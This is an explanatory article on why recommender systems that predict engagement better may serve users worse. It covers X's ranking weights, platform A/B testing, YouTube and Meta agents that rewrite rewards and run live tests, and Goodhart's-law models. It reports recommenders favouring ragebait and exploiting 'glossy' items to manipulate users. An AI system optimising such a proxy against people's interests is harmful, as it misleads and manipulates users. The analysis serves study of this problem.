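# Why recommender systems that get better at predicting engagement may serve people worse

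## What does a recommender system predict, and what is it for?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular person will see. Recommender systems choose the posts in Facebook and X feeds, the next video on YouTube, the songs in playlists on music services and the products on the front pages of online shops. They descend from the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which recommended an article to a reader if people with similar tastes had liked it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that the need for filtering has grown since then. Someone who follows a few hundred accounts cannot read everything those accounts post, let alone everything else on the platform, and wants to see the part that is worth their time.

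A search engine helps only people who know what to ask for, and nobody searches for an event they have not heard of. A recommender works without a query. It usually uses a record of what a person and millions of others did with earlier items to predict what that person will do with the next ones.

Critics argue that as recommender systems' predictions of engagement improve, a feed can drift further from what people value, grow more extreme, and favor posts that set groups against each other. In one version of this argument, Lerman (2026) claims in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the systems predict observable behavior, as they were designed to, and that the harm comes from the gap between that behavior and the human goals it is supposed to represent. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the systems work.

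### One request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its ranking code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to X's notes on the code, these are recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts that a retrieval model finds among everyone else's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August 2026 version, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

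A neural network then takes the person's history and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author, report the post, and so on through dozens of actions. None of these outputs is a measure of quality or relevance. The ranking code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

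score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post, a runs over the possible actions, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user takes action a on this post, and wₐ is the weight on that action. Unwelcome actions such as muting have negative weights. The weighted sum is the system's objective, the quantity the recommender is built to maximize. The network learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights. The company can therefore improve the predictions and change the objective independently of each other.

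After computing the sum, X adjusts the scores. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the person does not follow the account that posted it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, so that one account cannot fill the screen. X also spreads out similar posts. It then keeps the top 50, drops any that fail separate visibility checks, and shows 35.

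X then logs what the person does and uses the logs to train later versions of the network. Lerman describes this as a loop in which data on people's behavior shapes the algorithm, which determines what people see, which in turn affects their behavior. As a result, the network learns mostly about posts that an earlier version ranked highly. X partly offsets this by occasionally moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place, where it can collect some responses.

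### How a weight can put an argument first

Suppose two posts about a city's new bus network compete for a reader's attention. One explains clearly which routes will change, and the other taunts people who ride buses. Asked afterward, the reader would rate the explanation eight out of ten and the taunt three. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are those X published in August 2026, as listed in a Russian news report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

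| Action | Weight | Probability, explanation | Points | Probability, taunt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.0015 | −0.065 |
| Score | | | 0.048 | | 0.095 |

The taunt scores about twice as high, even though the reader is five times as likely to like the explanation and three times as likely to dismiss the taunt. If the taunt comes from a stranger, the 0.75 discount lowers its score to 0.071, which is still higher than the explanation's. This can happen even if every probability in the table is exactly right, because the ranking depends on the weight given to replies. Before any discount, the taunt ranks first only if that weight is above 3.2. The formula also gives an angry reply as much credit as a grateful one.

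Something close to this seems to have happened on X. In a post of August 18, 2026, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. X responded by raising the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the reader and the poster follow each other. Bier called this a "15x boost", but by the reading in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the base of 5, which makes it a fourfold increase. In the example, if the reader and the explanation's author followed each other, the explanation's score would rise to 0.108 and overtake the taunt's. Bier also said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, but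 he gave no data in that post, and Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed.

### X's weights as they stand

Each weight in the formula multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. A claim that spread soon after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, misread the formula by simply dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. X added a comment to the code explaining that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. If a report were exactly a thousand times less probable, the report term would subtract a little less than half of what the like term adds.

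X has kept changing the numbers. The most recent reading is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from about the start of December 2026 by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to a mutual contact's original post | 20 | 20 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
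| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew in four steps over those months. X has also begun to label posts written to attract replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies do not count toward such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in effect, because the last switch for it is missing from the public code, but thinks it probably is.

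The change is larger over a longer period. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays a reading of the code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as much as half a retweet. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times in August 2026. Any study of "the X algorithm" thus reflects the weights in use when the researchers collected their data.

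### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement is recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Platforms favor it partly because it is plentiful. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months and logged 84 million likes, shares and other actions. The last of its three surveys received 3,739 responses. A model that must estimate dozens of probabilities for each pairing of a person with a post can learn much more from this engagement data than from the survey responses. Engagement data also arrives within seconds, so engineers can quickly see whether a change has affected engagement.

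Platforms funded by advertising also earn more when people spend longer on them. But in many settings, according to a 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, optimizing content does not translate directly into revenue, and even ad-funded services often choose ads with a separate recommender that has a different objective. Subscription services depend on retention, which is whether a person is still using the service weeks or months later. Retention is probably closer to what any company wants in the long run, but it is much harder to train on because the outcome arrives late and no single post accounts for it.

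None of these quantities is the same as value to the user, which is how good an item is for someone by their own considered judgment. The closest thing to a direct measure of that value is stated preference, or what people say they want when asked. Few people answer surveys, and some who do answer carelessly or give the respectable reply, but surveys can capture things that behavior misses. A person may watch clips for forty minutes and say afterward that ten would have been plenty. Another may read a flood warning and act on it without ever pressing the like button. Retention can also mislead, because people come back out of habit.

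Lerman argues that a system trained on behavior will favor fast, emotional reactions over reflective choices, because such reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how strong this tendency is. It also seems unlikely that all engagement is equally impulsive. Copying a link to send to a friend takes more thought than tapping a heart, and pressing "not interested" is also recorded, and X weights it heavily. How far engagement departs from what people value must therefore depend partly on which actions a company chooses to count. Direct evidence of this gap on X includes a study of 715 American users, reported by Engadget, in which the feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those users' stated values.

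Companies have changed what they measure several times. Some of the early collaborative filters asked people to rate items, which is a form of stated preference. Web platforms then turned to clicks, which are far more plentiful, but a misleading headline can attract as many as a good article. YouTube moved from clicks and views to watch time in 2012, so that a video most viewers abandoned after ten seconds would no longer do well. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", which in practice gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. Both companies later surveyed a sample of users about whether a video had satisfied them or a post had been worth their time, and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. Each of these quantities is a proxy, something measurable used in place of the actual goal, and each replacement was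 meant to fix a fault in the previous one.

### A/B tests and the chronological feed

Platforms run A/B tests, which are experiments on live users, to decide whether to keep a change to the ranking. Engineers, or increasingly automated systems, randomly assign people to either a control group that keeps the existing ranking or a group that gets the new one. After days or weeks, the engineers compare averages, such as minutes per day or the share of people still active. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change.

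Outsiders can run such tests too. In the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder, remove and add posts on participants' screens. They compared five alternative rankings with a control group that kept the platforms' defaults. Their study also points to two limits of the method. Users take roughly three months to adjust to a change in a platform, so a two-week test may catch only their first reaction. And when only a small fraction of users gets a new ranking, the people who write posts have no reason to write differently. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts their rankings for everyone. More basically, a test compares rankings only on the outcomes that someone chose to record. A team that recorded only replies and minutes could well keep a ranking that puts the taunt above the explanation, on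 the basis of a sound experiment.

To measure the overall effect of engagement ranking, researchers usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no predictions. This baseline isn't neutral, because it favors accounts that post often or posted most recently. The two feeds can also differ in where their posts come from, as well as in how they are ordered. X's "For You" feed, for example, includes many posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. If a study finds more hostility in that feed than in a chronological one, the cause may be the ranking, the posts from unfollowed accounts, or both.

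## How do recommender systems improve, and how much of the work do they now do themselves?

A company can change a feed in four ways: retrain the network on newer logs, replace it with a better or larger one, let the system choose from more candidates, or rewrite the objective. Retraining and better networks both make predictions more accurate. Adding candidates leaves accuracy unchanged but gives the system more high-scoring posts to choose from. Rewriting the objective changes which posts score highly. Any of these can raise time spent, and companies tend to announce them all as better ranking, so a claim about what happens "as recommenders improve" has to specify the kind of improvement.

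### Four ways to change a feed

Recommender systems need retraining because interests and events change. A network last trained on data from June has no information about a bus map published in September. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps retraining GEM, the large model behind its ads, as new data arrives. It also plans updates to a second ads model, the Adaptive Ranking Model, that take effect almost immediately. Fast updates matter most for new posts. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that same-day posts made up more than 30% of recommended Reels, the company's short videos, over twice the share of a year earlier. She attributed the increase partly to ranking models that index new posts faster.

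A better network learns more from the same events. Early in 2026 Meta doubled the length of the behavior histories it uses to train Instagram's models. A large language model now analyzes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for qualities such as topic and tone, so the ranking models have information about a post before anyone has responded to it. The Adaptive Ranking Model has on the order of a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and still returns results in about a tenth of a second. This is partly because it processes a person's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate ad, which also reduces the computation needed to score each extra ad.

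A simple model can be used to estimate the effect of extra candidates. Suppose the engagement that different posts would get from one reader follows a bell curve, and the system's predictions have a correlation of r with that engagement. If the system shows the post with the highest prediction out of n, that post's expected engagement is r × m(n) standard deviations above the average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. That maximum is about 3.2 for a thousand posts and 3.9 for ten thousand. If r is 0.5, increasing the pool from a thousand posts to ten thousand raises the chosen post's expected engagement from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Raising r to about 0.59 while keeping the pool at a thousand would have the same effect.

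Meta is enlarging the pool of content it can recommend. It automatically translates and dubs videos, and more than half a billion people on each of Facebook and Instagram watch these versions every week. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company's image and video generators would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

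Rewriting the objective requires no new data, network or posts, as X's change to its reply weight shows.

### YouTube's two agents

Engineers used to do nearly all the work of improving a recommender system by hand. They had an idea, edited the code, trained a model, checked it against logged data and then ran an A/B test. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube has given much of that routine to two agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task. The agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and first worked on the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page.

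The offline agent starts up every five minutes to propose changes, launch training runs and score the results. It works in three specialized roles because a single agent that had to read the whole codebase began to make things up at around 400,000 tokens. One role changes the optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts the network. Another changes the architecture, the layout of the network's layers. The third changes the reward, which is Wang and colleagues' term for the objective. Each role typically edits about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition.

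The agent scores changes to the optimizer and the architecture by their loss, which measures prediction error on logged data. It cannot compare rewards this way, because clicks alone are easier to predict than clicks and satisfaction together, so the click-only reward would always have the lower loss. For rewards, the agent instead uses a proxy such as the correlation between the model's predictions and long watches.

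Once a day the online agent ranks all the candidates so far. It sends the best to live tests, ends tests that no longer look promising, and records outcomes in a journal that both agents read. Wang and colleagues ran several versions of the optimizer search, each six times with 70 ideas per run, and the version without any history from the journal did worst. A smaller Gemini model did nearly as badly even with the full history, so stronger language models will probably speed up the search.

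People supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. The agents run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers run them. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Without guidance, the agents began making trivial adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1, until the engineers told them to balance safe changes with bolder ones.

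### What the launches gained

Wang and colleagues report the effect of each launch on two metrics, one for YouTube as a whole and one for the part of YouTube where the model runs. The figures are percentage changes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change | All of YouTube | That part only |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch page** | | |
| New optimizer | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
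| Training four times faster | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated layers | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
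| **A second part of YouTube** | | |
| New optimizer | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| New network design | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10 (0.98 to 1.22) |

A successful launch on the watch page raised the YouTube-wide metric by roughly 0.05% and the page's own metric by 0.1% to 0.2%, which is respectable for a mature product. The agents' average gain was larger than the gains from 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand over the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one. But this comparison is per launch, and the agents had many more tries. The one large gain, 1.10%, came from a design that Google published in 2016, which suggests that the second part of YouTube had been tuned less.

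Small gains can add up. If each launch raises a metric by a fraction g, and the gains multiply, n launches raise it by (1 + g)ⁿ − 1. At 0.1% per launch, 100 launches raise it by 10.5% and 250 raise it by 28%. At 0.2% per launch, 100 launches raise it by 22%. Multiplied together, the gains from the seven watch-page launches come to 0.91% on the page and 0.20% across YouTube. If those launches took about six months, ten years at that pace would add about 20% on the page and 4% across the site.

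Real gains will probably fall short of this. Two changes tested in parallel may correct the same errors, in which case launching both achieves little more than launching one. A gain on one page can also come from reduced use of another. The refined gates raised the watch page's metric, but the estimated effect across YouTube was slightly negative. People may have just moved from one part of the site to another, or the site-wide effect may have been too small to detect.

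When agents run so many tests, useless changes can also look successful by luck. If a hundred useless changes were tested live with the same precision, the luckiest would appear to raise the YouTube-wide metric by about 0.05%, as much as the agents' successful launches did. The local gains are harder to explain by luck. A company can check the total gain by keeping a small group of users on the old system for a year and comparing them with everyone else, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

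Easy improvements also run out. *MLE Agents* (2026), which describes agents that work on large-scale search ranking, lists three main obstacles: gains that level off after the early wins, slow feedback, and offline scores that do not always predict live results. Its best model raised the number of searches by 0.23% in an A/B test.

### When the agent writes the reward

The agent's work on the reward is most relevant to the case against engagement ranking, because it changes what the system maximizes. The agent first queries the user logs for possible patterns, such as people watching shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward, trains a model on it and scores the result.

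In the version that YouTube launched, the agent multiplied the existing formula by a new term for whether the person is actively engaging with content. This could well be an improvement if it gives less credit to videos that keep playing after the viewer has left the room. It could also undervalue a lecture that someone listens to with the phone face down. Which happens more depends on how the code detects activity, which Wang and colleagues do not disclose. In a later launch, the system retuned four reward settings in two weeks using only live tests, after engineers had tried for months to find settings that improved both metrics.

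Wang and colleagues say that the ultimate goal is long-term user satisfaction, and the hundred or so signals available for building a reward include survey responses. Elsewhere they describe the new rewards as targeting long-term engagement, and the reward role's stated task is to find signals that predict engagement. They treat the two goals as close to interchangeable, which is the assumption in dispute. The live results cannot settle the dispute because the paper does not name the metrics that improved. They appear in its printed prompts only as "Metric#1" and "Metric#2".

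### Ads, shops and the pace at Meta

Meta has built a similar system, the Ranking Engineer Agent, but it works only on the code of models that rank ads. It draws up a plan from past experiments and published research, estimates how much computing it will need, and asks an engineer to approve both. It then tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of the approved computing on the best. It shuts down during training runs that take hours or days and resumes when they end.

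Meta says that three engineers using the agent prepared improvements for eight models, work that once took two engineers per model. It also says that the agent doubled average "model accuracy" over the baseline across six models, but it doesn't define the measure. Doubling accuracy itself would be very surprising in a mature ads system, so Meta may mean that the gains in accuracy doubled.

Meta reports more modest business effects for its large ads models, though they are well above YouTube's fractions of a percent. GEM raised ad conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. The Adaptive Ranking Model raised conversions by 3% and click-through by 5% for the users it served. Ads differ from posts in that someone pays for a specific result, but the technology may not stay separate for long. GEM already learns from how people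 respond to ordinary posts as well as ads, and Meta is building models to rank both.

For ordinary posts and videos, the best recent figures on time spent come from Meta's earnings calls. The company said ranking improvements in the first quarter of 2026 increased time spent on Reels within Instagram by 10%, and video watch time on Facebook in the United States and Canada by 9%. In the second quarter, time spent on Instagram rose by a double-digit percentage from a year earlier, largely because of better recommendations.

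These numbers are much larger than YouTube's, but the gains from a single release are much closer at the two companies. Meta's largest ranking release for Reels to date combined a new architecture with longer user histories and raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. At 0.1% a launch, a 10% gain would take about 95 launches. Time spent may also respond more strongly than the number of visits, since people can stay longer without coming back more often, and minutes on Reels may partly replace minutes elsewhere on Instagram. Companies also choose which figures to give investors, and Meta published no confidence intervals with these. Li called the release's gains in reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", which assumes that more engagement means a better match.

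Even Meta's own statements don't make clear whether progress is speeding up. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2026 that the company was seeing "an increasing return" on its efforts to raise engagement. But when Meta's engineers introduced the Ranking Engineer Agent, they wrote that meaningful improvements had become harder to find as the models matured. These statements could both be true if Meta is spending enough on computing and automation to make up for the added difficulty.

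### What "self-improving" means here

Some systems also revise their own working methods. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a set of agents at Alibaba that edit a shopping recommender and record every attempt. Every five rounds, one agent condenses the record into written rules. One rule was that whenever accuracy stalled, the model should be trained on harder wrong answers, meaning popular items the user had not chosen. Applying it in round 27 of a 50-round run improved accuracy by 2.31%, the largest single gain. In a separate test, the final model was 2.1% less accurate when the rules were frozen and 3.5% less accurate when the record of past attempts was removed. In a seven-day A/B test on an advertising platform in Southeast Asia, the finished model raised ad revenue by 1.85% and click-through by 1.02%.

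*AgentX* (2026) goes further, claiming "compounding returns" from a production system that keeps refining its own agents. *EvoRec* only weakly supports this claim. Its rules helped, but the last of the run's largest changes came in round 36 and made the model worse. The language model behind the agents stayed the same throughout, so the agents accumulated notes without improving in underlying ability.

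The changes are mostly familiar engineering. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents strong published recommenders and twelve hours on one graphics processor to improve them. The agents beat the originals on five of six tasks, with an average improvement of 16.1%, but they rarely altered the core algorithm. YouTube's gated layers also resemble a published design. Such borrowing can still help a lot. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) points out that a large company may run dozens of ranking models and have only enough staff to try a small share of known techniques on each.

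People also keep control over parts of the process, to varying degrees. In the system that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, agents do everything from research to offline evaluation, and engineers decide what goes into a live test and what reaches all users. YouTube's online agent starts and stops live tests itself, within limits that people set. *EvoRec* runs without human help until it reaches a target score, goes ten rounds without progress or completes 50 rounds.

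In all of these systems the search is automated, while people at the company still decide what counts as success. Wang and colleagues make the division explicit by writing YouTube's task as two nested problems:

θ*(Φ) = arg min_θ L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = arg max_Φ M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

In the first line, training finds the network weights θ that minimize the loss L on the logged data D, given a configuration Φ, which includes the optimizer, the architecture and the reward. In the second, the agents look for the configuration whose trained network does best on the live metrics M, while keeping costs and other constraints G within a limit C. The agents can change anything in Φ, including the reward, but they can't change M. The same agents would look for changes that improve survey answers or increase minutes watched, depending on which YouTube put at the top of its list of metrics.

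## Why can a more accurate prediction of engagement serve people worse?

When a platform's predictions improve but its objective stays the same, it can show people more of what they respond to. This helps them if the objective covers everything they care about, but it can harm them if the objective leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that AI research often assumes, without saying so, that better optimization produces more value for the person the system works for. They think content recommendation is perhaps the clearest example of stronger optimization doing damage because the objective is incomplete.

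Applied to a feed, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A recommender ranks posts by how much engagement it predicts from a person.
2. Engagement reflects a post's value to that person only in part. The rest is the discrepancy, which includes the pull of a misleading headline or the urge to answer an insult.
3. As predictions improve, the posts that really do get the most engagement reach the top more often.
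4. Those posts are worth less to the person than the posts they displace.
5. So better predictions leave the person worse off, for as long as the objective stays the same.

The first premise is roughly true of the large platforms, and the third is close to a definition of better prediction. The second has an exception. According to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), maximizing engagement also maximizes value to users if they make every choice deliberately, so the gap between engagement and value depends on people sometimes acting on impulse. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which is hard to settle because platforms have little or no data on what their users get out of a post.

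In the bus network example, the taunt scored higher than the explanation, even though the reader valued the explanation more. A system with poor predictions would sometimes overrate the explanation or underrate the taunt, and so rank the explanation first by accident, while a perfect predictor would always rank the taunt first.

### A model with four quantities

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. For one reader and one pool of candidate posts, let V be a post's value to the reader, D the discrepancy, E the engagement, N the error in the prediction, and S the predicted engagement that the system sorts by:

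E = V + D

S = E + N

All of these are measured from the pool's average, so a post with V = 0 is as good as a random pick. Assume that V, D and N follow bell curves (normal distributions) and that the error is independent of both V and D. The best estimate of V from S is then S × Cov(V, S) / Var(S). Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. Because N is independent, Cov(V, S) equals Cov(V, E), and Var(S) equals Var(E) + Var(N). A post whose predicted engagement is z standard deviations above the average therefore has

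expected V = z × Cov(V, E) / √(Var(E) + Var(N))

The prediction error appears only under the square root, so reducing it makes the result larger in magnitude without changing its sign. Better prediction therefore amplifies the effect of whatever relation engagement already has to value, good or bad.

The table shows this for a post two standard deviations above the average, or in about the top 2%. In the first case, V and D are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, D has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with V, whose standard deviation is still 1, so posts with more pull tend to be worse.

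| | Error variance 4 | Error variance 1 | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrepancy independent of value** | | | |
| Expected engagement | 1.63 | 2.31 | 2.83 |
| Expected value | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| **Discrepancy opposed to value** | | | |
| Expected engagement | 1.49 | 2.15 | 2.68 |
| Expected value | −0.50 | −0.72 | −0.89 |

Engagement rises by almost the same amount in both cases. An A/B test that measured only engagement would look like a success either way, even though readers in the second case are worse off.

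The second case needs fairly special conditions. Cov(V, E) equals Var(V) + Cov(V, D), which is negative only if the discrepancy varies more than value does and has a strong negative correlation with it. If D has a standard deviation of 2 and V has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation must be below −0.5. If the standard deviations were equal, it would have to be below −1, which is impossible.

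The formula can also be written with the correlation r between prediction and engagement, which appeared earlier in the estimate of what extra candidates are worth:

expected V = SD(V) × ρ × r × z

Here SD(V) is the standard deviation of value and ρ is the correlation between value and engagement, which is 0.71 in the first case and −0.45 in the second. Better predictions raise r, a larger pool of candidates raises z, and a new objective changes ρ. A 1% rise in r makes the expected value 1% better in the first case and 1% worse in the second. Going from a thousand candidates to ten thousand changes the expected value of the top post by about a fifth, in the same directions.

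So if everything follows a bell curve, better predictions or more candidates can worsen a feed only if it was already worse than a random selection. It would be surprising if a whole feed were that bad. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments typically find 1% to 9% more long-term daily activity among people with engagement-ranked feeds than among people with chronological ones. Some people may come back out of habit, but it seems unlikely that so many would prefer a feed that was worse than random. It is more plausible that ρ is positive for most posts and negative for some kinds, in which case better prediction would strengthen both the positive and the negative relation.

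### Which part of engagement the system learns

The model treats prediction error as random noise. But real systems improve by learning specific things, such as how a person responds to a certain tone, and this can reverse the result for the first case.

Suppose again that V and D are independent, with variance 1 each, and that an old system predicts V perfectly but has no information about D. A post two standard deviations above the mean in its ranking has a value of 2 and an expected engagement of 2. A new system also predicts D perfectly, so it predicts engagement perfectly. Posts at the same level in its ranking have an expected engagement of 2.83 and an expected value of 1.41. Engagement has risen by 41%, but value has fallen by 29%, because the new system selects partly for the discrepancy. If the old system had predicted only D, the same upgrade would have raised expected value from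 0 to 1.41.

Whether better prediction serves people worse therefore depends largely on what a system learns last. If emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, as Lerman argues, recommenders probably learned much of the discrepancy early, and further progress might recover some of the value they missed. But a system that can already predict which topics a person follows may have little left to learn except which headlines that person cannot resist.

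*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a version of this problem. A platform offers a user one of several products, and the user learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. With AI, the platform can learn from other users' experience which products are glossy. It can use this information both to help users and to manipulate them, according to *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an account of the model from the think tank Brookings.

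Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether better predictions help users depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform gains little by exploiting it, and users benefit from better recommendations. If it lasts, users end up worse off, and a larger range of products can add to the harm because the platform has more glossy, low-quality ones to choose from. A misleading headline loses its gloss within seconds of a click, but a confident false claim about diet could keep its gloss for years, since few readers will ever learn it was wrong.

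### Stronger selection and Goodhart's law

Bell curves are a mild assumption because they make extreme values very rare. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when selection becomes extreme. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

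El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which corresponds to E = V + D with no prediction error. They then select the top fraction α of items by the measure and calculate the correlation between measure and goal among those items. If the correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, further selection is useless, which they call the weak Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further selection does harm, which they call the strong Goodhart's law.

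The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. Wealth has a heavy tail and height has a light one, since many people are ten times as rich as the average but nobody is ten times as tall. When the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly and the expected goal keeps rising. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, the expected goal can rise at first and then fall.

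For example, suppose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is independent of it and follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−2.5 above some small minimum. The feed admits every post whose engagement exceeds a bar. If the bar is 1.2, a post with value 1 needs a discrepancy above 0.2, while a post with value 0 needs one above 1.2, so the first is 88 times as likely to get in. If the bar is 3, they need discrepancies above 2 and 3, and the ratio drops to 2.8. If the bar is 10, the ratio is 1.3. Admission then depends almost entirely on the discrepancy, and the expected value of the admitted posts falls back toward 0.5, the average for all posts.

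A feed that sorts the admitted posts by engagement will also tend to put the worthless ones first. A worthless post needs a larger discrepancy to get in than a post of value 1 does, and when a power-law discrepancy has to exceed a higher threshold, it tends to exceed it by more. With the bar at 3, the admitted posts of value 1 have an average engagement of about 4.3, and the worthless ones average 5.

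A poor predictor cannot find the rare posts with extreme engagement, so it selects some ordinary good posts by mistake. A better predictor can fill a feed with posts whose engagement is past the point where value peaks, even if the number of candidates and slots stays the same.

### How selective is too selective?

For a heavy-tailed discrepancy between measure and goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang place the danger point at roughly α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where α is the share of items selected and ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all items. Selecting a smaller share than this is risky. The threshold is about the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, which is about 1%, and no engagement measure is likely to correlate nearly that closely with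 what people value. Taken at face value, the rule puts every large feed well past the danger point.

But the rule's accuracy depends on its assumption about tails. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the correlation among the top items doesn't weaken much until selection reaches about one item in fifty billion. They also work through a case in which the goal has a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the discrepancy. Their rule puts the danger point at about one item in 256, but the harm begins at about one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes almost perfect at the very top, because an item with an extreme score is then nearly always extremely good.

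When a heavy-tailed discrepancy is independent of value, the expected value of the selected posts falls back to that of a random pick, but no lower. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training language models, separately proves a similar result. Under sufficiently strict selection, a heavy-tailed error leaves the expected value of the goal unchanged, while an independent light-tailed error lets it grow without limit. These effects could make engagement ranking no better than shuffling the posts, but they could not make it worse.

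### When the worst posts have the largest discrepancy

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It classifies outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal, and adds a "benign" category in which the measure stops being informative at its highest values but the goal keeps rising.

In their first scenario, the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and may depend on each other in any way. They find that the outcome is benign and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when tails are light. But their proof requires the goal to vary more than the discrepancy does. The second case in the table above breaks that condition, because the discrepancy has a variance of 4 and value has a variance of 1. Under the same formula, expected value then falls by a third of a point for every extra point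 of engagement, even though neither distribution has heavy tails.

In the second scenario, large discrepancies go with low values, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible level and far below the average of a random pick. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. The shape parameter b is higher for lighter tails. Doubling the bar eventually cuts the expected goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4. The damage therefore depends on which posts have the large discrepancies as well as on the weight of the tail.

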